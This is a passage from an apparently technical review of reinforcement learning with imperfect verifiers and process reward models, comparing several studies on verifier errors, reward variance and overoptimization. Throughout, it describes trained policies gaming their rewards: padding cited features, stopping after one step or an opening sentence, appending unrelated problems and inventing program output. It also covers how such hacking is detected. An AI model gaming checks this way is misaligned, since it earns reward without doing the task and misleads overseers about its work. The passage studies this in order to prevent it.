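minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In one case, a model cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, so the score was about 0.55. This score judges the reasons for a decision, but it gives the whole explanation one number instead of scoring each step as a PRM does.

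The researchers then built flawed verifiers by changing one part of the calculation at a time.

| Verifier | How it differs from the exact score |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | Checks only whether the explanation states the right decision |
| Sufficiency | Measures how far the cited features fix the decision, ignoring superfluous ones |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision |
| Noise | Flips each feature between cited and not cited with a fixed probability |
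| Grouped features | Treats related features as the same |
| Missing rule | Uses a copy of the program with one rule deleted |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features |

Before training, they audited the verifiers on prepared explanations of 60 requests. Some explanations were faithful. Others gave only half the reason, cited every feature, cited only irrelevant features, stated the wrong decision or gave no reason. The selection error was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier (Somers' D = −0.01), 0.208 for sufficiency (D = 0.58) and 0.132 for recall only (D = 0.74). The outcome-only verifier was no better than chance because faithful and unfaithful explanations usually state the same decision.

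### Four results of training

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each verifier, using groups of eight explanations. They measured the policy's true score, which was 0.731 before training, on 96 requests to programs it had not seen in training. The table gives selection errors from a second audit, which used the training programs and also covered the judge and the missing rule. The level error is the verifier's average score minus the true average, so it is positive when the verifier scores too high on average. A step carries a signal if the scores in its group differ. Two values in a cell come from two runs.

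| Verifier | Selection error | Level error | Steps with a signal | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 139, 126 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 82, 99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 13 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 150 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 150 | 0.678, 0.648 |
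| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 150 | 0.641 |
| Grouped features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 141, 138 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Missing rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 134, 146 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 124 | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the policy learned to pad its explanations with extra cited features. In one sufficiency run, the average number cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. Citing nearly every feature almost guarantees that the cited features determine the decision, so the verifier gave these explanations nearly the maximum score while their true score fell below its starting value. The explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.

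The outcome-only verifier's scores saturated, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from. This verifier had the worst selection error but did less damage than sufficiency because it rarely changed the policy.

Noise weakened the signal. The policy still improved when each of ten features had a 5 per cent chance of being flipped, but it ended below its starting score at 15 and 30 per cent. At 15 per cent, the flips change the cited set in about 80 per cent of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

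The remaining verifiers did little or no harm, even when their scores were too high or too low on average. By the end of training, the verifier with a missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average, but the policy did about as well as with the exact score. The judge scored the untrained policy's explanations at 0.884 on average, when their true score was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit this. However, the judge's selection error in the audit was only 0.090, which suggested otherwise, and the policy indeed reached 0.865.

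The judge was the only learned verifier in the experiment, as the researchers had degraded all the others by hand. Its task was easier than a PRM's because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and exact software did the rest.

### A formula for the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final score of the two exact runs, 0.871, minus a run's own final score. They fitted the relation

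damage ≈ β × *s* × *u*

where *s* is the selection error in the second audit and *u* is the share of steps with a signal. The slope β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.071, less than half the actual 0.158.

The formula has an R² of 0.72 for optimistic verifiers and 0.78 for pessimistic ones, using the usual comparison with predicting the average damage. The fit looks closer, at 0.94 and 0.90, when the formula's errors are compared with those of predicting no damage at all. There were only 13 runs, and the researchers fitted the formula after the runs had finished. They also measured *u* over each whole run. To predict a new run, a developer would have to estimate *u* from a short pilot, and *u* could change later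 as the scores saturate.

The researchers' explanation for the steeper slope is that an optimistic verifier rewards bad behaviour the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one wastes signal by mislabelling good behaviour. However, every optimistic verifier made consistent errors, while the only pessimistic verifiers that did much damage were those with random noise. The steeper slope could therefore be due to the consistency of the errors rather than to optimism.

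A repeat of the experiment used different software, two models of about 4 billion parameters and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten new runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The slope was again steeper for optimistic verifiers, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.3 originally. The 95 per cent interval for the new ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the repeat supports the direction of the difference but leaves its size very uncertain.

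The amount of damage did not replicate. For sufficiency, it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The table compares the original formula's predictions with the results of the first replication.

| Verifier | Predicted damage | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| Sufficiency | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| Grouped features | 0.065 | 0.040 |
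| Missing rule | 0.051 | −0.004 |

All four predictions are too high. The formula also predicts that the outcome-only verifier would do the most damage, but sufficiency did more. The ordering replicated only in part, although the researchers conclude that it did replicate. Sufficiency was consistently worse than the missing rule, but the outcome-only verifier was hard to rank. It did damage of 0.019 in one later run and 0.094 in another that differed only in random seed.

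Neither the number of trained weights nor their numerical precision explained the smaller damage. The policy's initial skill mattered for one model. After longer preliminary training, the damage from sufficiency rose from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests a policy needs some skill before it can exploit this flaw.

The training method can matter as much as the verifier, so an audit of the verifier alone could not have predicted the results of an earlier version of the training. That version used a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of each update. The policy's true score collapsed to 0.083 with 15 per cent noise, and even one run with the exact score ended at 0.401.

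The researchers also audited verifiers on 14 real access-control programs and again found a selection error near 0.5 for the outcome-only verifier. But explaining these programs was too easy a task to test whether the audit predicts the result of training on them. Even the exact score gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the flawed verifiers did measurable damage.

### Accuracy and the spread of rewards

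The outcome-only runs show that a reward can fail by not distinguishing between answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem mathematically in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They compare accuracy, the share of output pairs that a reward model orders correctly, with reward variance, the variance of its scores over the current policy's outputs for a prompt.

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent outputs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If a PRM scores three answers 0.981, 0.982 and 0.983, it can rank them perfectly even though the scores have almost no variance.

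Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the true score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This happens because a small variance makes the gradient, which directs the updates, small and keeps it from growing quickly.

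They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that orders almost every pair wrongly. For M possible outputs, the second model's accuracy is at most 2/M, which is the accuracy of a model that ranks the best output first and all the others in reverse order. Such a model's tau is close to −1, but the policy can still learn to produce the best output if the model scores that output far above the rest.

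This proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every possible output, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. It shows what can happen but doesn't establish how often it happens. The researchers report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some experiments, a learned reward with higher variance gave better results than the true reward.

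Dividing by the group's standard deviation should partly offset a small spread, but it can't help when all the scores are equal. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a PRM that separates one policy's answers well can give nearly equal scores to another's.

The benchmark *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) seems to support accuracy as a predictor. It contains 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Experts marked a solution as valid only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. The researchers then used several verifiers to train two base models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. With the learned verifiers, a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and the verifier accepted its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the trained models' average scores on seven other benchmarks.

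| Verifier | Accuracy on PRIME | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 17.1 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify | 65.9% | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 41.7 | 47.1 |

For the last five verifiers, a straight-line fit between verifier accuracy and the trained model's score has an R² of 0.937 for the smaller model and 0.920 for the larger one. With only five verifiers, the 95 per cent interval for the smaller model's R² runs from about 0.35 to nearly 1. Wang and colleagues left Math-Verify, which compares final answers by fixed rules, out of the fit. Including it lowers R² to about 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger one. Math-Verify was 7 percentage points less accurate than CompassVerifier, yet the smaller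 model scored slightly higher when trained with Math-Verify.

The five verifiers also differed in how well they recognised correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. CompassVerifier judged 4.7 per cent of these cases correctly and GPT-OSS-120B 45.9 per cent, and the other three fell between them in the same order as their overall accuracy. A policy can learn to write such solutions, so overall accuracy may have predicted training well partly because it was correlated with this skill.

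An experiment with a single verifier supports this explanation. The two trained models averaged 37.1 and 43.2 when GPT-OSS-120B checked only final answers, and 41.7 and 47.1 when it also checked the reasoning. Checking only final answers gave a less useful reward even though the verifier was more accurate at it on PRIME, at 90.0 per cent against 81.6 per cent for whole solutions.

Differences in design can largely explain why the two papers seem to disagree. PRIME's verifiers give only 0 or 1, so they can't give good and bad solutions scores that are correctly ordered but nearly equal. If a verifier accepts a share *q* of a policy's solutions to a problem, the reward variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Another difference is that Razin and colleagues study the speed of learning, while Wang and colleagues trained each policy until its reward levelled off. Accuracy can therefore predict the final result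 among similar verifiers even if it doesn't in general. A PRM with continuous scores is closer to the case that Razin and colleagues analyse.

Other evidence suggests a weaker relation than PRIME does. In the experiments on reward models described earlier, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of only 0.610 with the results of reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and finds that accuracy predicts the results of training only coarsely. In one study it cites, judges that were up to 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse, while those at 92 per cent or above improved it. PRIME's verifiers all improved their policies despite scoring between 66 and 82 per cent, so a threshold from one benchmark doesn't apply to another. In another study, a verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify raised the trained policy's result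 by only 0.8 points.

### Random errors

For binary rewards, we can calculate how much random errors weaken the training signal. Let *f* be the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong answer and *m* the probability that it rejects a right one. If these probabilities are the same for every wrong and every right answer, then

expected reward = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) × true reward

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant *f*, so the signal is on average 1 − *f* − *m* times as strong as with an exact verifier. With *f* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, the factor is 0.7. Gupta and Joshi note that dividing by the group's standard deviation adds a further factor.

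For a binary verifier, 1 − *f* − *m* is also the Somers' D between its verdicts and the truth, so we can find exactly how much signal remains on average by measuring rank agreement before training. If the value is positive, training should still move in the right direction, only more slowly. At 0 there is nothing to learn, and below 0 training moves in the wrong direction.

The experiments in the survey only partly fit this prediction. In one, flipping the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions gave a factor of 0.2, but the policy still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 without noise. A different model collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, even though the factor was higher, at 0.4. In another experiment, two verifiers both had a factor of 0.3, but the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared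 with 20.8 without noise.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on short programming exercises. A program's true reward was the share of three tests it passed. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result in a whole group of programs with probability *p*. A reward *r* then becomes 1 − *r*, so every difference from the mean changes sign. The average signal is

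(1 − *p*) × signal − *p* × signal = (1 − 2*p*) × signal

At *p* = 0.2, the signal averages 60 per cent of its normal strength. The trained policy's average score still stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free score of 0.890 at every tested *p* up to 0.2. It was 2 points lower at *p* = 0.3 and much lower at 0.4 and above. The 95 per cent interval for the difference at *p* = 0.2 ran from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so the true loss could be larger than 1 point.

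Other kinds of noise did more harm at the same error rate. The table shows the best scores of one 8-billion-parameter policy at an error rate of 10 per cent.

| What the noise reverses | Best true score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 |
| All results of individual programs | 0.864 |
| Individual test results | 0.854 |

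Reversing whole groups and reversing individual programs both leave the same expected rank agreement between the noisy and true rewards (a Somers' D of 0.8), but the policy did worse when the noise affected individual programs. Only two runs used noise on individual programs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Groups in which every program fails may explain part of the difference. Reversing all the rewards in such a group gives every program a reward of 1, so there is still no signal. But if noise reverses each reward independently with probability 0.1, some but not all programs will receive a reward of 1 in about 57 per cent of such groups of eight, and training will then encourage failed programs. A rank correlation can't show this because it leaves out groups whose true scores are all equal.

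### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Plesner and colleagues drew new verifier errors each time the policy returned to a problem, so the policy could not learn when the verifier would be wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied systematic errors, which depend on the answer itself, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models answered about 20 per cent of problems correctly before training and about 90 per cent after training with an exact verifier.

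| Error in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | True score stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | True score stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | True score falls almost to zero |

Rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language-detection software misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic because only correct answers could earn a reward.

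Wrong acceptances are more dangerous than wrong rejections because the policy can earn rewards without doing the task. A verifier that accepted answers close to the right one was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the training signal disappeared, as in the outcome-only runs described earlier.

"Certainly" and "python" differ in what else the policy learns with the word. Most answers that opened with "Certainly" still contained correct arithmetic. With "python", the policy learned to write program code and then invent its output, so training encouraged a method that gave wrong answers.

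Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average training signal that an exact verifier would have given to all the answers containing a trigger. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong answers, whose exact signals are +1 and −1 respectively after division by the standard deviation. The trigger's conditional advantage is −1 if only the wrong answers contain it and +1 if only the right ones do.

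They then used many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage made the true score collapse, while common phrases with a positive one made it level off too early. Rare phrases with a negative advantage usually faded during training and did no harm. Rare phrases with a positive advantage could spread along with correct answers and then stop further improvement.

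Researchers can measure the frequency and conditional advantage of a trigger before training, but only if they know what the trigger is. A rare trigger may barely affect a rank correlation measured on the untrained policy's answers, even though training can make the trigger common. This is why the initial error rate did not predict which runs would collapse.

Arunkumar and colleagues found the weakness in their audit because some of their prepared explanations cited every feature, which is almost exactly what the policy later learned to do. If they had audited only the untrained policy's own explanations, such padding might have been too rare to affect the selection error much.

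But better test examples don't solve the whole problem. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted nearby answers so that it accepted them only if they were above the right answer, or only if they were below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial selection error was lower, but the policies trained with it did worse. This is likely because the original verifier accepted errors in both directions, while the new one pushed the policy towards consistently guessing too high or too low. Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as an answer to Egashira and colleagues' finding that error rates don't predict the result of training, but here it would rank the two verifiers in the wrong order.

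Gupta and Joshi argue that the distinction between random and systematic errors resolves most of the apparent conflict between these studies. Plesner and colleagues report a result that supports this. They replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass, and trained one policy with each judge. The best true score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. In the run with the smaller judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the true score fell. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect programs.

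A trained PRM resembles these judges more than random noise, because it normally gives the same text the same score. If it overrates a particular kind of step, it will do so whenever the policy writes one.

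## How do trained models exploit step rewards, and can agreement be maintained?

A PRM's agreement with an exact verifier can disappear during training even if the PRM never changes. Researchers measure agreement on outputs sampled before training. Training then makes outputs the PRM scores highly more common, including kinds that were rare in that sample. In the invented example below, a policy writes three kinds of answer.

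| Answer | True score | PRM score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 1 | 0.9 | 49% | 5% |
| Flawed solution | 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 0% |
| Opening sentence only | 0 | 1.0 | 1% | 95% |

Before training, the AUC is 0.98, because only one wrong answer in 51 outscores the sound solutions. After training, every wrong answer outscores them, so the AUC is 0. The average PRM score rises from 0.55 to 0.995, while the average true score falls from 0.49 to 0.05.

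Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this kind of decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model as the true scorer and trained smaller ones on its judgements. As they optimised outputs against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the true score peaked and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gain in true score followed the formula

*d*(α − β*d*)

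Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original policy's. The constants α and β differ between reward models, and the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Agreement on the initial samples mainly concerns α, the initial rate of improvement, and reveals little about β, which determines how soon the decline begins. According to the summary in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it.

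Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the starting policy part of their definition of reward hacking. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's outputs. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy had. To see how this can happen, let *P* be the proxy and *R* the true reward, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the starting policy's outputs. If their Pearson correlation there is *r*, then

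*P* = *rR* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*

where *Z* is uncorrelated with *R* on those outputs. On average *Z* is 0 at the start, but training can raise *P* by raising *Z* alone. How far *Z* can rise depends on how far the policy moves, which gives a lower bound:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much training has changed the output probabilities. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has gained one standard deviation. If training doubled the probability of half the outputs and eliminated the rest, χ² is 1 and the true reward has gained at least 0.5 standard deviations. If it made a fifth of the outputs five times as likely and eliminated the rest, χ² is 4 and the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² during training instead of the more usual KL divergence.

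### Training against PRMs that seemed robust

Tiwari and colleagues tested PRMs before and after training. They first had a language model edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured how much each edit changed the score. One PRM, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of success, so they used its last step score. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is built to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score. The table gives the average changes.

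| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless edits barely changed the PRMs' scores, but broken logic affected them unevenly. The paper reports conflicting results for solutions paired with unrelated questions. Its main text says that the Skywork PRM's score typically fell by about 0.8 and the Qwen PRM's hardly changed, whereas these averages, from its appendix, show a larger drop for Qwen. It is therefore unclear which PRM better detects that a solution belongs to another question. In a separate test, deliberately optimised text greatly inflated the smallest PRM's scores for flawed solutions but had little or no such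 effect on two larger PRMs.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then stop. That sentence contains no error, so its minimum step score is high.

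To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. Since accuracy had hardly improved in training, the remaining gain could come from something other than better reasoning that also survives rewording, such as longer or more elaborate calculations.

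The same kind of edit had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02. The comparison is rough, because the earlier test used a larger Skywork PRM and different problems. But it suggests that the policy learned particular wordings that raise the PRM's score, so the small effect of rewording ordinary solutions was a poor guide to the effect of rewording the trained policy's solutions.

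The experiment can't show how much a better reward would have improved accuracy. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3 to 4 per cent means solving about one of them. A policy that almost never finds the right answer would get little training signal even from an exact verifier, and Tiwari and colleagues report no run with exact rewards for comparison.

### Correct step scores in a faulty formula

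A better PRM can't repair a bad reward formula. Suppose the reward is the share of correct steps, and a four-step solution contains one error. Its reward is 3/4, or 0.75. If the policy adds four trivial but correct steps, such as restating numbers from the question, the reward rises to 7/8, or 0.875. Every step score is exact and the AUC for individual steps is 1, yet the solution is still wrong. In general, adding one correct step to a solution with *w* wrong steps out of *n* raises this reward by

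*w* / (*n*(*n* + 1))

so padding helps only flawed solutions.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed this problem in training. Their PRM writes a verdict on each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

0.4 × (share of steps accepted) + 0.6 × (1 if the PRM accepts the solution, otherwise 0)

The policy learned to divide simple operations into many small steps. It correctly solved the same number problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The formula used to train this policy led to the lowest accuracy of the four compared.

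The share of accepted steps has a weight of only 0.4, but in some groups it is the only source of differences in reward. If the PRM rejects every solution in a group, a solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30 and its padded version earns 0.35. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies this gap.

Another formula had the opposite effect. It gave each of a solution's *K* steps a reward of +1/*K* if the PRM accepted it and −1/*K* if not. Training subtracted the average step reward μ from each of these, divided by their standard deviation, and credited the opening words of the solution with the sum over all steps. Before the division, the sums for two fully correct solutions are

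- four steps: 4 × (1/4 − μ) = 1 − 4μ
- one step: 1 − μ

If μ is 0.2, the four-step solution gets 0.2 and the one-step solution gets 0.8, although both are correct and every step score is exact. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. The PRM still treated the merged text as several steps, but it typically marked the first step as correct, so the policy kept receiving a positive training signal.

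A third exploit in the same study came mainly from the PRM's judgements. When there were no rules for answer format, the policy attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a question whose answer was 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The PRM gave this output a reward of 1. Within 50 to 100 steps, the average reward reached 1 while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to 0.

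Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving 0 to any output that didn't have exactly one marked answer, placed at the very end. They also dropped the step average and used only the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. The trained policy then averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for a policy trained by checking final answers exactly. Some of these benchmarks are small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the result shows that a policy can improve with a PRM's verdict as its reward.

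### Stopping after one correct step

Using the minimum step score as the reward removes the incentive to add trivial steps, because a correct step can't raise the score of an earlier wrong one. But it also encourages the model to stop early, since each further step could score low. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes experiments with a reward that approximates this minimum.

In the study, researchers built two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter language model and the same solutions. One learned from human step labels, and the other from the language model's own estimates of where the first error was. Their average accuracies in best-of-8 selection on three mathematics benchmarks were almost identical, at 60.0 and 60.1 per cent, but they behaved very differently as rewards for training.

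| Policy | PRM with human labels | PRM without human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacking from about iteration 30 | Hacking from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking before iteration 50 | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |

Equal performance at selection therefore did not show which PRM a policy could exploit more easily. The best-of-8 answers were an existing policy's attempts to solve the problems, so they probably included few or none of the outputs that training later favoured.

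With the human-labelled PRM, the policies ended up writing nothing or only a blank line, which earned a reward of about 0.65. With the other PRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct step and stop. Asked to solve |2*n* − 7| = 3 for *n*, it explained that 2*n* − 7 could be 3 or −3 and went no further. This scored 0.99, and five other published examples scored between 0.94 and 0.99. These steps are valid, so they should get high validity scores. The flaw is in the formula, which doesn't require the policy to finish. An empty output, however, contains no reasoning for the PRM to judge.

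The researchers also trained a third PRM with standard supervised training, but used labels generated by the PRM trained without human labels. With this third PRM, the empty outputs disappeared, and Qwen2.5-7B instead wrote its entire solution as one long step. This suggests that the kind of exploit depends more on the labels than on the training method, although the researchers tested only one policy this way.

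Adding an exact reward for the right final answer on 10 per cent of the problems did not reliably help. With the human-labelled PRM, hacking began earlier in one run of the smallest policy than without the exact reward. The exact reward may have been too small. If a correct answer earns 1 on a tenth of the problems, the exact reward adds at most 0.1 on average. If stopping early raises a policy's PRM score by more than that, the policy still earns more total reward. The study did not test a larger weight or more problems with exact rewards.

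The paper that proposed the minimum-based method argued that it delays hacking, but that hacking is inevitable when a PRM is the only reward. The completed runs count against the claim of inevitability, at least over 532 iterations, but they don't show that longer training would also have been safe.

### Padding under an exact verifier

Even an exact verifier can encourage padding if the formula rewards the wrong things. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used the same access-control program as the experiments with degraded verifiers, but this time a policy could query the program up to 30 times before it named the features that forced a decision. Apart from a small penalty for some queries, the reward for an answer was the sum of these parts, all of which software computed exactly.

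| Part of the reward | Original weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Finishes without being cut off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The cited features determine the decision | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| They are exactly a minimal sufficient reason | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Each surplus feature | 0 | −0.05 |

With the original weights, 25 training steps raised the reward by 0.012. Exact answers fell from 58 to 33 per cent, and the average number of surplus features grew from 0.5 to 2.0. The test used only 24 requests, so the fall in exact answers was six requests.

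The weights explain why a policy would pad its answers. Suppose the only minimal sufficient reason has three features. The policy has identified two and narrowed the third to three equally likely candidates. It can guess one candidate or cite all three.

| Answer | Chance of being exact | Expected reward, original | Expected reward, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two known features and one guess | 33% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
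| Two known features and all three candidates | 0% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Citing every candidate earns a higher reward under the original weights, even though the answer can then never be exact, and a lower reward under the corrected ones. Improving the verifier could not have fixed this, because the verifier was already perfect.

The correction removed the incentive to pad but did not make training reliable. The share of exact answers rose from 63 to 83 per cent on the 24 requests used to monitor training, but only from 53 to 56 per cent on 64 other requests, an increase that could easily be chance. A second run, from a separately trained copy of the starting policy, ended with 6 per cent exact answers. Its reward fell too, so the policy had become worse at the task rather than exploiting the formula.

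### Repeating the comparison during training

If an exact verifier is available, researchers can draw new answers from the current policy at regular intervals and score them with both the PRM and the verifier. Rescoring the original sample with a fixed PRM would only reproduce the earlier scores and correlation.

A rank correlation on current answers isn't enough by itself, because it can stay high when the policy collapses. If the policy writes only an opening sentence for a problem, there is no order to recover, so the problem is left out of the average. If this happens on 47 of 50 problems, the average correlation over the other three might still be 0.8. Reporting the number of problems with an order to recover would reveal the collapse, as would reporting the average PRM and exact scores.

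Comparing average scores also takes fewer samples than estimating a rank correlation. If the differences between PRM and exact scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average difference over 400 independent answers has a standard error of 0.02. Answers to the same problem are not independent, so the real error will be larger, but a change of 0.1 should usually be detectable. A constant difference may be harmless, as it was for some of the degraded verifiers. The clearest warning is a PRM average that rises while the exact average falls.

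Some collapses can be detected without exact labels. In the study of PRMs with and without human labels, hacking coincided with a sudden rise in reward and KL divergence and a sharp drop in answer length. Step inflation appears as a steady rise in the number of steps. But monitoring length alone can miss an exploit, and would have missed the padding under the degraded verifiers.

Detecting hacking early is worthwhile because the policy may already have improved. The study saved its policies every 50 iterations. With the human-labelled PRM, the last usable versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.8 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2 per cent after training on exact final answers alone. With further training, these policies would have ended up writing almost nothing.

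Reddy M and Karmakar propose an automatic alarm that computes the average absolute difference between a learned scorer's scores and exact scores on newly checked outputs. When this difference exceeds a threshold, training gives the learned reward less weight and collects more exact labels. When they tested the alarm in a training run, it failed the success criterion they had set beforehand.

In one of their simpler experiments, the true score of the selected programs fell from 0.154 to 0.125 over ten rounds of selection with a fixed scorer, while the average error stayed at about 0.10. An alarm that triggered only when the average error rose would have missed this decline.

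### Labelling the outputs a scorer now prefers

Exact labels can also be used to update the scorer, as Reddy M and Karmakar did in the same ten-round experiment, with the fixed scorer as the baseline. In each round, they sampled 512 programs, ran the 32 that the learned scorer rated highest to get their true scores, and retrained the scorer with these results added. This concentrates the labels on the programs that selection would favour.

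In the earlier best-of-N example, 1 per cent of answers were worthless but received the highest scores. A sample of 512 answers would contain about five of these. Labelling the 32 highest-scoring answers would normally catch all five, while labelling 32 at random would catch at least one only about a quarter of the time.

In the artificial programming language, 300 labels for preferred programs improved the scorer more than 3,000 labels for random ones. Labelling preferred programs also worked better than labelling those the scorer was most uncertain about, probably because the most damaging errors are confident ones. When an adversary searched for programs that the scorer overrated, retraining reduced the overrating from about 0.27 to almost 0. But the advantage over random labels did not carry over to real code, so the tenfold reduction in labels may depend on how simple the artificial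 programs and their scorer were.

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested retraining the scorer during group-relative training. With a fixed scorer, the learned score rose while the true score, measured by running the programs, fell by 90 per cent. When they updated the scorer with a 10 per cent stream of exact labels, the true score ended six times as high as with the fixed one. If both figures refer to the same starting level, the policy still lost about 40 per cent of its original true score.

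A control run updated the scorer equally often, but with labels from a language model instead of from running the programs, and the policy did worse. This suggests that the benefit depended on the exact labels and not just on frequent retraining.

The highest-scoring outputs, even once labeled, are a poor sample for measuring agreement. Their learned scores are all similar, so range restriction lowers the correlation, and the sample leaves out good answers that the scorer underrates. Researchers therefore need a separate random sample from the current policy to check whether retraining has worked. If they also retrain on that sample, they need a new one for the next check.

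### Penalties and combinations of PRMs

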